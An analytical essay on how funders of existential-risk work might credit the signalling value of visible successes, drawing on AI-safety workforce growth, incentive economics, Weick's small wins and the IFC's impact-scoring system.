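AI safety has grown fast enough to offer a rough test of how visible success affects recruitment. Its organisations employed the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Technical research staff doubled from 300 to 600, while policy, governance and advocacy staff grew from 100 to 500. These counts miss many academics and others who work on AI safety elsewhere, and include some staff of broader institutes who work mostly on other subjects.

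Some of this growth would have happened anyway. A trend fitted to the data available in 2022 predicted 484 technical workers by 2025, and the later count found 620. Growth may have sped up, or the later count may have been more thorough.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two counts, and the pattern of growth is more consistent with alarm at what AI can do than with success in making AI safe. A technical success should mainly attract technical researchers, yet the non-technical workforce grew much faster. About 40% of non-technical workers in 2025 were at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including government bodies in Britain and the United States, and campaign groups such as Pause AI, which recruit by warning people about AI. The largest new employer, the European AI Office, fits this explanation less well, because its main job is to enforce a law that the European Commission proposed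 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The same event can also be both a win and a warning. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that one forum respondent had called a success for safety research. A student who joined the field in 2023 may have done so because ChatGPT frightened them, because they saw it as proof that a safety technique worked, or just because they learned from the news that such jobs existed.

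We can't tell these explanations apart from two headcounts, especially since headcount also depends on how many salaries funders will pay. Monthly applications to training programmes would be a better measure of interest. Researchers could compare applications in areas with a recent celebrated result and similar areas without one, much as Jin and colleagues did with prizes. They could also ask recruits why they joined, but they would need to ask people who considered the field why they decided against it, too.

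Warnings might recruit better than successes if people judge the case for joining by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that the field can do anything about it. Someone who puts the first at 5% and the second at 20% gets 1%. A win that raises their estimate of the field's chance to 55.6%, as the pilot did for its donors, brings the product to 2.8%, while a warning that raises their estimate of the risk to 20% brings it to 4%.

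Either the win or the warning can backfire. If the win also makes the person think the danger is under control, and they lower its probability from 5% to 2%, the product falls back to 1.1%. If the warning makes them despair, and they now give the field only a 5% chance of helping, the product falls back to 1%.

The result also depends on the audience. If someone already puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, a warning can at most double the product, while the same win still multiplies it by 2.8. So warnings should work best on people who haven't worried about the problem, and wins should work best on people who are worried but doubt they can help. The forum user who accepted most of the arguments about AI risk but could find no achievements to point to belongs to the second group.

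### What a recruit is worth

To add recruits to the estimate, an evaluator needs a value for one person-year of work. If a field of 2,000 people who have each worked for five years has removed 50 basis points of existential risk, the average is 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.005 basis points per person-year. Twenty recruits who stay for five years supply 100 person-years. If half of them would otherwise have done equally useful work elsewhere, the net gain is 50 person-years, which would remove 0.25 basis points of risk at that average rate.

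The inputs are very uncertain. For AI safety, NunoSempere uses ranges of 1 to 200 basis points for the risk removed so far, 300 to 10,000 people for the size of the community, and three to seven years for the average career to date. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time, then all of them together.

| Assumption | Basis points per person-year | Value of the twenty recruits, in basis points |
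|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 1 basis point removed | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 200 basis points removed | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10,000 people | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 300 people | 0.033 | 1.7 |
| Seven years each | 0.0036 | 0.18 |
| Three years each | 0.0083 | 0.42 |
| All inputs at their least favourable | 0.000014 | 0.0007 |
| All inputs at their most favourable | 0.22 | 11 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 15,000, though it's unlikely that every input lies at the same end of its range. If the community has increased the risk, which NunoSempere considers possible, an average recruit does harm.

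A commenter on *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* tried a different calculation for MATS, a programme that trains new AI-safety researchers. The commenter assumed that 3,000 person-years of research had solved 1% of the problem of giving a superintelligent AI goals that people would endorse, and that a full solution was half of what humanity needs to survive. An average person-year of research is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.017 basis points, more than three times the central figure in the table. The commenter had first guessed 1,000 person-years, then tripled this because it seemed low, and called the estimate terrible but better than nothing. Someone replied that it was unclear what "half of what humanity needs" meant in terms of risk, and that such a figure could mislead donors who knew little about the subject.

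Recruits also need salaries, which at $100,000 a year would cost $10 million for 100 person-years. At Linch's lower price of $100 million per basis point, that money could instead remove 0.1 basis points of risk. If the salaries are entirely new spending by the field's existing funders, the net gain in the central case falls from 0.25 to 0.15 basis points.

The figure of 0.25 basis points also assumes that the win has already happened. Team A's pilot, which had a 0.18 chance of success, would get credit for 0.045 basis points, minus the value of anyone a failure would drive away. If the same people would have joined a year later because of the next alarming AI model, a win in AI safety adds only one year of work from each of them, and its value falls from 0.25 to 0.05 basis points.

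### Why the next recruit may be worth less than the average one

The people who joined a field first probably took the most promising problems. If the risk removed grows with the square root of the work done, increasing the work from 10,000 person-years to 10,050 raises the total reduction from 50 basis points to about 50.125. The twenty recruits then add about 0.125 basis points, half of what they would add at the average rate per person-year.

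A few exceptional people may also account for most of the past reduction, a possibility NunoSempere raises for AI safety. If 100 of the 2,000 workers produced 40 of the 50 basis points, the other 1,900 averaged only about 0.001 basis points per person-year. Twenty recruits with nobody exceptional among them would add about 0.05 basis points after displacement. If newcomers were as likely as earlier recruits to be exceptional, the average would still be right, but most groups of twenty would fall below it and a few would far exceed it.

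If employers would have filled the same twenty posts without the win, the field gains only the difference in value between the people they hire and those they would have hired otherwise. If the new hires are 10% better, their 100 person-years are worth 0.05 basis points more than the alternative, before accounting for any displacement. If the win also attracts money, employers can avoid this problem by funding new posts.

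Late recruits could also be better than average, because some able people wait until a field looks respectable. In the prize study, the winning topics gained 47% more of their disciplines' most cited scientists than the matched topics did. NunoSempere thinks MATS, which selects its participants carefully, is probably at least as cost-effective as the AI-safety community on average.

### A fuller model

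The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models that track recruits through their careers instead of assigning each one the field's average. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures the recruits' output in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity who works on adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). Work on a topic that the Center considers ten times as relevant counts ten times as much.

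The simplest version of the model assumes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 years of work ahead after graduating. It also assumes that without the programme they would do work irrelevant to safety. The gain is 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 quality-adjusted years. The full model adjusts for their likely jobs, their ability, the relevance of their research, changes in productivity and the chance that they leave AI. It also subtracts the value of the work they would have done without the programme. Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, on the reasoning that early researchers have more influence over a young field.

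| Adjustments included so far | Undergraduate research stipends ($50,000) | University student group ($350,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 28 | 180 |
| Likely jobs | 130 | 170 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | 980 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and delay | 17 | 50 |

The last step removes 98% of the stipends' estimated value, because most undergraduates won't do their main research for years. The student group's estimate falls less because some of its members are already doing PhDs. The discount is disputable, since some people think the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI systems than exist today. The model's inputs are "first-pass guesses". It also leaves out policy work, so five years spent persuading DNA companies to screen their orders would add nothing to a recruit's estimated value.

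An evaluator could use the same method for a visible win by comparing the careers people would have with and without it. They would have to estimate how the win changes the chance of applying, being hired and staying, and the studies of science give only loose guidance on this. Discounting for delay is easier. At a discount rate of 20% a year, five years of work that starts immediately counts as 3.4 years, so the twenty recruits are worth 0.17 basis points instead of 0.25. If they need four years of training first, they are worth 0.07 basis points. This discount would replace the timing factor t in the earlier formula.

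## What happens when funders reward visible wins

Every estimate so far has concerned a single project, whose team would have done the same work however the funder valued publicity. If a large funder announces that it will add signalling value to the score of every application, some teams will choose different projects or describe the same ones differently. An estimate that was right for the first pilot may then be wrong for later ones.

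### The case for small wins

An argument from psychology supports rewarding visible wins. Karl Weick's *Small Wins* (1984) defines a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". Weick thinks people often describe social problems on a scale that leaves them unable to act. Urgency helps people with tasks they already know how to do, but on unfamiliar tasks it narrows their attention and sends them back to old habits. If nobody knows how to prevent an engineered pandemic, telling a team that humanity's survival depends on it may make its work worse. Persuading one DNA company to screen its orders is a more manageable problem.

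Weick also expects each win to make the next one easier, because new allies bring ideas and money flows to winners. When William Ruckelshaus became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s, his mandate covered every kind of pollution. He found an 80-year-old law that let him sue cities over water pollution, and announced five lawsuits on the agency's first day. Air pollution was more visible, but the lawsuits could start at once and showed that the agency could act. Small wins also suit busy officials. A 1977 inquiry found that members of the US House of Representatives had about 11 minutes of an 11-hour day for reading they chose themselves. That is enough time to read that DNA companies now screen their orders, but not to read a model of pandemic risk.

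Weick's evidence is a collection of cases, mostly successes, but one suggests a limit to small wins. In a study of five DuPont rayon plants, minor technical changes accounted for at least 79% of the savings from new techniques in four plants and 46% in the fifth. But the minor improvements had almost stopped ten to fifteen years after a major change, perhaps because small wins gradually use up the opportunities that a major change creates.

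Some problems also divide into small wins better than others. Weick compares small wins to counting a thousand sheets of paper in stacks. Someone interrupted while counting a single pile can lose track of 999 sheets, but someone who makes stacks of ten and a hundred loses at most 27. Reducing water pollution is like counting in stacks, since a city that stops discharging sewage cleans its own river whatever other cities do. DNA screening may be different, because if nine companies out of ten screen, an attacker can order from the tenth, so most of the protection may arrive with the last agreement. In that case, a funder that paid equally for each agreement would spend 90% of its money before getting most of the benefit.

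### Work that shows and work that doesn't

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why rewarding the measurable part of a job can be worse than offering no reward at all. In a simple version of their model, a team spends v months on visible work and r months on long-path research:

team's payoff = s + bv − C(v + r)

Here s is a fixed grant, b is a bonus for each month of visible work, and C is the cost of the effort, which depends only on the total number of months. The team likes its work enough to do ten months without a bonus. When b is zero, it doesn't mind how it divides the time, so it will do two months of visible work and eight of research if the funder asks. When b is even slightly above zero, moving a month from research to visible work raises the team's payoff and leaves C unchanged, so the team moves all eight. A larger bonus buys extra months, but all of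 them go to visible work.

If the visible work is useless without the research, the best bonus is zero, even though the funder can measure the visible work perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom had in mind cases such as teachers' pay, where rewarding teachers for their pupils' test scores may lead them to teach less of whatever the tests leave out.

Real teams care which work they do, so they probably won't switch completely. Suppose a bonus leads a team to add two months of visible work and drop one month of research. If a month of visible work removes 0.01 basis points of risk and a month of research removes 0.03, the funder pays the bonus and gets 0.01 basis points less risk reduction than before.

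Few grants include an explicit bonus for visible wins, but a team that expects its next grant to depend on its last announcement has much the same incentive. On the four-step path to a food for use after a nuclear war, a team credited for each successful feeding trial could test a new food every year and never negotiate with a government. Yet the last step added eight times as much to the chance of protection as the first.

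Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A funder could reward one team for its pilots and give another a fixed grant for several years of research, but a fixed grant also pays a team that does very little. Rewarding visible wins is less of a problem when the visible work helps the research, since a bonus may then increase both. Weick calls small wins miniature experiments that reveal allies and obstacles nobody could see beforehand, but a team learns little from them if it has arranged the results.

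### Demonstrations and experiments

Weick describes how the community organiser Saul Alinsky persuaded a demoralised neighbourhood to picket for the return of an infant medical service. Alinsky knew that the authorities would restore it if anyone asked, so a request would have had the same direct value. The picket's only additional benefit was that it energised the residents, because they believed they had won a fight.

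Funders of new technology face the same problem. In *The Value of Experimentation, Not Demonstration*, Clark and Patt argue for joint experiments in the US Department of Defense. Organisers can learn something unexpected from an experiment, whereas a demonstration staged to succeed shows an audience what the organisers already know. The National Academies' *The Role of Experimentation Campaigns in the Air Force Innovation Life Cycle* (2016) describes an early stage of innovation in which organisations expect, and in some ways encourage, many failures because far-reaching ideas are so uncertain.

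Compare team A's pilot with a staged alternative. In the pilot, the chance of success was 0.5 if the field was tractable and 0.1 if it wasn't. Suppose that another team approaches a company whose managers have nearly decided to screen their orders anyway, which raises those chances to 0.95 and 0.9. Donors who know how each team chose its company, and who start at 0.2, should respond as follows:

| | Pilot | Staged demonstration |
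|---|---|---|
| Chance of a win | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Donors' belief after a win | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Donors' belief after a failure | 0.122 | 0.111 |

A funder that paid a fixed sum for each win would pay the second team five times as much on average as the first, even though its demonstration gives donors almost no information. The funder could instead pay for each test, whatever the result, according to how much the result might change people's decisions. For example, a foundation that gives only when its belief reaches 0.5 would give after a successful pilot but not after a successful demonstration, so the demonstration would earn nothing. Paying this way works only if the funder can tell a pilot from a demonstration before the result, and the second team has a strong incentive to call its demonstration a pilot.

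### Failures that nobody hears about

When donors see every result and give in proportion to their belief, the expected gains and losses cancel. A team can raise its expected donations by announcing its wins and not reporting its failures. If team A does this and donors don't know that the pilot took place, a failure leaves their belief at 0.2. Their average belief becomes 0.18 × 0.556 + 0.82 × 0.2, or 0.264. Expected donations rise from $20 million to $26.4 million, whereas an honestly reported pilot would leave them unchanged.

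Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose the team runs five such pilots, succeeds once and announces only the success. Naive donors raise their belief that the field is tractable to 0.556. But assuming the pilots are otherwise independent, the probability of exactly one success in five is 0.156 if the field is tractable and 0.328 if it isn't. The full record is therefore evidence against tractability, and donors who saw it should lower their belief to 0.106.

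Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, explained why silence should not fool a more suspicious audience. Suppose each team knows what share of dangerous orders its software catches, and can prove it at no cost but can't fake the proof. The shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If every team kept quiet, donors would assume an average of 50%, so any team above 50% would publish its result. Donors would then assume that the silent teams averaged 25%, so those above 25% would publish too. This continues until only the worst team has nothing to gain by publishing, and donors assume that any silent team has the worst possible result.

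The argument depends on donors knowing that the team has a result to publish. Suppose they think there is only an even chance that team A ran its pilot. Out of 1,000 similar cases, they would hear nothing in the 500 with no pilot and the 410 with a failed one. The field is tractable in 100 of the first group and 50 of the second, so silence should lower their belief that the field is tractable to 150/910, or 0.165. They are then no longer fooled on average. But this correction also cuts funding from $20 million to $16.5 million for a field in which nobody ran a pilot, perhaps because everyone was busy with slower research.

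An evaluator has a reason to count the extra $6.4 million from naive donors, because it is a consequence of the pilot and pays for the same research as any other money. But if the donors' original belief of 0.2 was reasonable, they now value the field too highly, and their money might have done more good elsewhere. Donors may also find out about the hidden failures. If that would cost the field $50 million in later gifts, a 13% chance of it cancels the gain. Much of that loss would fall on other teams, so the team hiding its failures has little reason to take all of it into account.

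A confident evaluator may have a better argument for hiding failures. Someone who puts the probability of tractability at 0.4 expects donors to reach an average belief of 0.235 if they hear every result, but 0.29 if they hear only about wins. Hiding failures therefore seems to bring donors closer to the truth, but it raises their belief just as much when the evaluator is wrong, and leaves them no way to find out. Many people also think that deceiving donors wrongs them whatever the money achieves, and would refuse to count the gain. A funder can reach the same policy without settling that question, because teams would hide their failures from the funder too.

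### Momentum or complacency

A win can also mislead people even when it is announced accurately. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It reduced radioactive fallout, and further arms treaties followed. But testing continued underground, and the American public's campaign against nuclear weapons faded. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that the campaign faded partly because the danger seemed to have receded and partly because the Vietnam War drew activists' attention elsewhere.

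The treaty could therefore be an example of either momentum or complacency, and Weick's cases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In 1972, after a campaign by the Task Force on Gay Liberation, the Library of Congress stopped classifying books on gay liberation under abnormal sexual relations. Larger reforms followed over the next few decades, but it is hard to say whether the change in the catalogue helped. Weick observes that feminists had more success removing sexism from English than removing it from legislation through the Equal Rights Amendment. This shows that the smaller goal was easier to reach, but if small wins reliably led to large ones, the change in language should also have helped the amendment.

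Animal welfare presents the same difficulty. The share of American hens kept outside cages has risen, which shows that one reform has continued to spread, but not whether people who buy cage-free eggs now feel less need for further reforms. Researchers could test this by comparing donations and support for new laws in places that recently won a reform with those in similar places that narrowly missed one.

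Weick says that big wins provoke big countermeasures and raise expectations, making the next win harder, while opponents often overlook small ones. Big wins may also cause more complacency. Few people would think that one company's agreement had ended the danger of engineered pandemics, but an industry-wide agreement might give officials that impression. If a law requiring every supplier to screen would remove one basis point of risk, a 10% chance that news of the agreement leads officials to abandon the law reduces its expected benefit by 0.1 basis points, which equals the entire direct value of a successful pilot. The team could make that less likely by announcing how many suppliers still do not screen, but attackers would find that information useful.

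### Attention from the wrong people

For AI, the unwanted audience may include the imitators NunoSempere worries about, some of whom may care more about private gain than about the risk to everyone. In the 2023 forum thread, participants debated whether writing about AI's dangers had itself sped up the technology. One pointed out that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, had both recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Altman had also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the same dangers, had done more than anyone to speed up AI.

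The same participant thought it might have been better to keep the ideas within a small community, but granted that without public writing there might be hardly any AI-safety researchers, and that a catastrophe would then come later but be more likely. Perhaps the researchers could have written only for academics, though most AI academics had dismissed the subject. Another participant thought Musk might have become involved even without the book, possibly by starting a company with no interest in safety.

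Nobody can settle this dispute by observing what would have happened otherwise, but we can calculate how much harm would outweigh the benefit. Suppose a celebrated success in AI safety attracts the twenty recruits from the earlier example, who remove 0.25 basis points of risk. The publicity also inspires a new company, whose competition makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. If each lost month of preparation adds one basis point of risk, losing about a week cancels the recruits' entire risk reduction. An evaluator cannot detect a one-week change in a whole industry's progress, so may not know whether the signalling value of such a win is positive.

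A team can limit unwanted attention by describing its success privately to a few funders and officials. But then fewer new donors hear about the success, and fewer outsiders can check whether it is real. Asteroid defence needs less secrecy, because reporting that astronomers have found more asteroids doesn't encourage anyone to direct one at Earth.

### A lender that scores demonstration effects

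One institution already gives credit for something similar to signalling value. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries, hopes that others will copy the projects it finances. For example, if a cement company makes money from a low-carbon process, its competitors may adopt it. According to IFC's *Anticipated Impact Measurement and Monitoring*, IFC has given every new investment since January 2018 a score for its expected impact, and has scored more than 2,900 projects. Devex's *IFC's new way to measure development impact* quotes a vice president who said at the launch of the scoring system that IFC wanted to select projects by their impact and to create incentives.

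IFC's *AIMM Guidance Note* (2026) sets out the rules. Staff give one rating for project outcomes, such as jobs and cleaner air, and another for market outcomes, which include imitation by competitors. The market rating depends on how developed the market is, how innovative the project is, and how easily the innovation could spread. Staff judge the last of these partly by the project's visibility, so being visible can directly earn a project points. They then convert each rating into a number:

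| Rating | Points | Points if the outcome is high-risk, before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 50 | 37.5 |
| Strong | 30 | 22.5 |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 |
| Marginal | 4 | 3 |

IFC rounds each number to a multiple of two, then adds them. A project with a strong rating for direct outcomes and a strong but high-risk rating for the market scores 30 + 22, or 52. Projects that contribute enough to climate goals or inclusion get another 10 points. IFC also tries to avoid double counting. For example, if a project creates jobs both at the company and among its suppliers, staff count only one of these effects towards the rating.

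The market rating contributes at most 50 points but can still dominate the score. A project with marginal direct outcomes and a very strong market rating gets 54, while one with strong direct outcomes and a moderate market rating gets 42. Even if the first project's market outcome is high-risk, the two projects tie. An expected-value estimate would multiply the benefit by its probability, whereas IFC never deducts more than a quarter for risk. Staff are supposed to apply this deduction only to outcomes they consider achievable. But if they considered a market effect with a 40% chance of occurring achievable, it would keep about three quarters of its points.

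The ratings leave a lot to judgement. Bretton Woods Project's notes on the new system, *Measuring impact* (2017), record the board's concern about subjectivity. Raising a rating from moderate to strong adds 18 points. For that year's new projects, IFC's *Measuring Up* (2019) set targets of an average score of 56 and a very strong rating for market creation in 15% of cases. Staff who have to meet such targets have a reason to rate generously, though this doesn't prove that they did. IFC (2024) reported that active projects averaged 49, compared with 51 at approval, and concluded that they were broadly delivering what it had expected.

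The World Bank Group's evaluators were less confident about the market ratings. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) examined 21 projects scored under the system and found that 43% of their market outcomes had no indicator in the tracking system, compared with 17% of project outcomes. After excluding eight projects that had ended early, it found that IFC had never tracked, or could not track, 11 of the 14 remaining market outcomes (79%), compared with 18% of 94 project outcomes. IFC normally checks market outcomes only once, around the fifth year, so the average for active projects presumably includes many original guesses.

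Fourteen outcomes are a small sample, and the effects may be easier to check than the tracking suggests. In a wider review of 173 projects, the evaluators could not verify 12% of market outcomes, compared with 11% of project outcomes. They planned to examine the tracking again, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Concept Note RAP 2025*.

One failed project shows how signalling value can depend on direct value. IFC backed a company in Central Asia that planned to turn municipal waste into fertiliser, and expected its involvement to reassure city governments and other investors. The company struggled with production and customers didn't want the product, so the project stopped and IFC's endorsement persuaded nobody.

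Imitation isn't always useful either. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Identifying Market Creating Opportunities* found that IFC's support had increased competition without consistently lowering prices, and found little evidence on whether market creation had made poor people better off. Itad's *Compass Portfolio Evaluation 2* (2020) looked for private money that followed demonstrations in climate finance. It traced $208 million to renewable energy and $217 million to suppliers of solar systems, but only 1% of the total went to resilience and none to energy efficiency. In six other programmes it found only interim results, such as imitators that needed as much subsidy as the original. A funder's publicised successes in existential-risk work might likewise attract money mostly to the projects that are easiest to explain.

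### How a funder could limit the damage

Evaluators could see that IFC had neglected its market outcomes partly because IFC rates them separately. A funder of existential-risk work could likewise list signalling value separately. At $100 million per basis point, the pilot's direct value was 0.018 basis points and its signalling value 0.045, so listing them separately would show that about 70% of the gross benefit depended on a guess about one donor. But if the funder still awards grants based on the total, this won't stop teams from choosing more visible work.

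The funder could change the incentive more directly by capping the credit for a project's signalling value at its direct value. The pilot's total, after its cost of 0.02, would fall from 0.043 to 0.016, which is still enough to justify funding it. A sham win and a picket like Alinsky's would get no credit. But the funder would also reject a good project that has little direct value but could persuade a large foundation close to its cut-off. Teams would also have a new reason to exaggerate direct value, because each basis point they add would let them claim another for signalling. That exaggeration is the hardest to catch, because nobody can observe the fall in risk. The funder might do better to send applications that exceed the cap to a second reader instead of reducing their credit.

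Registering predictions in advance would help with hidden failures. Before each pilot, the team would publish what counts as success, how likely it is and how much money it expects the pilot to bring in. Donors would then know that five pilots had taken place, even if the team announced only one result, and they would know which teams had not run a pilot. If a registered team announced nothing, donors would lower their belief to 0.122. For a silent team doing long-term research, their belief would stay at 0.2 instead of falling to 0.165, as it would without registration, so registration also protects researchers who have no results to show.

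IFC has a strict version of this rule. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023* (2023) notes that IFC can't change a project's development objectives, indicators or targets after board approval, even if an event like COVID-19 transforms the market. This stops staff from lowering a target they are about to miss, but may make a sensible project look like a failure. A funder could keep the original prediction and let the team add a dated explanation. The funder would also need patience, since ten unrelated pilots, each with an 18% chance of success, would all fail about 14% of the time. Registration doesn't stop teams from choosing easy targets. The staged demonstration would meet its target 91% of the time, so the funder still has to ask what anyone would learn from it.

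Publishing failures costs a team more than registering predictions does, because some donors will give less and others may stop giving. A funder that wants honest results could promise a year of salaries to any team that runs its test as planned and publishes the outcome. Weick advises keeping the stakes small, so that people don't treat one setback as proof that nothing works.

Partners may also object. *Across the "Second Valley of Death"* (2017), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, recommends that the US government judge clean-energy demonstrations partly by how well they share information with potential users of the technology, but concedes that this may make private partners less willing to invest. A DNA company might similarly refuse to join a pilot if a failure would be published under its name. The team could publish the result without naming the company, which would also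 avoid telling an attacker where to place an order.
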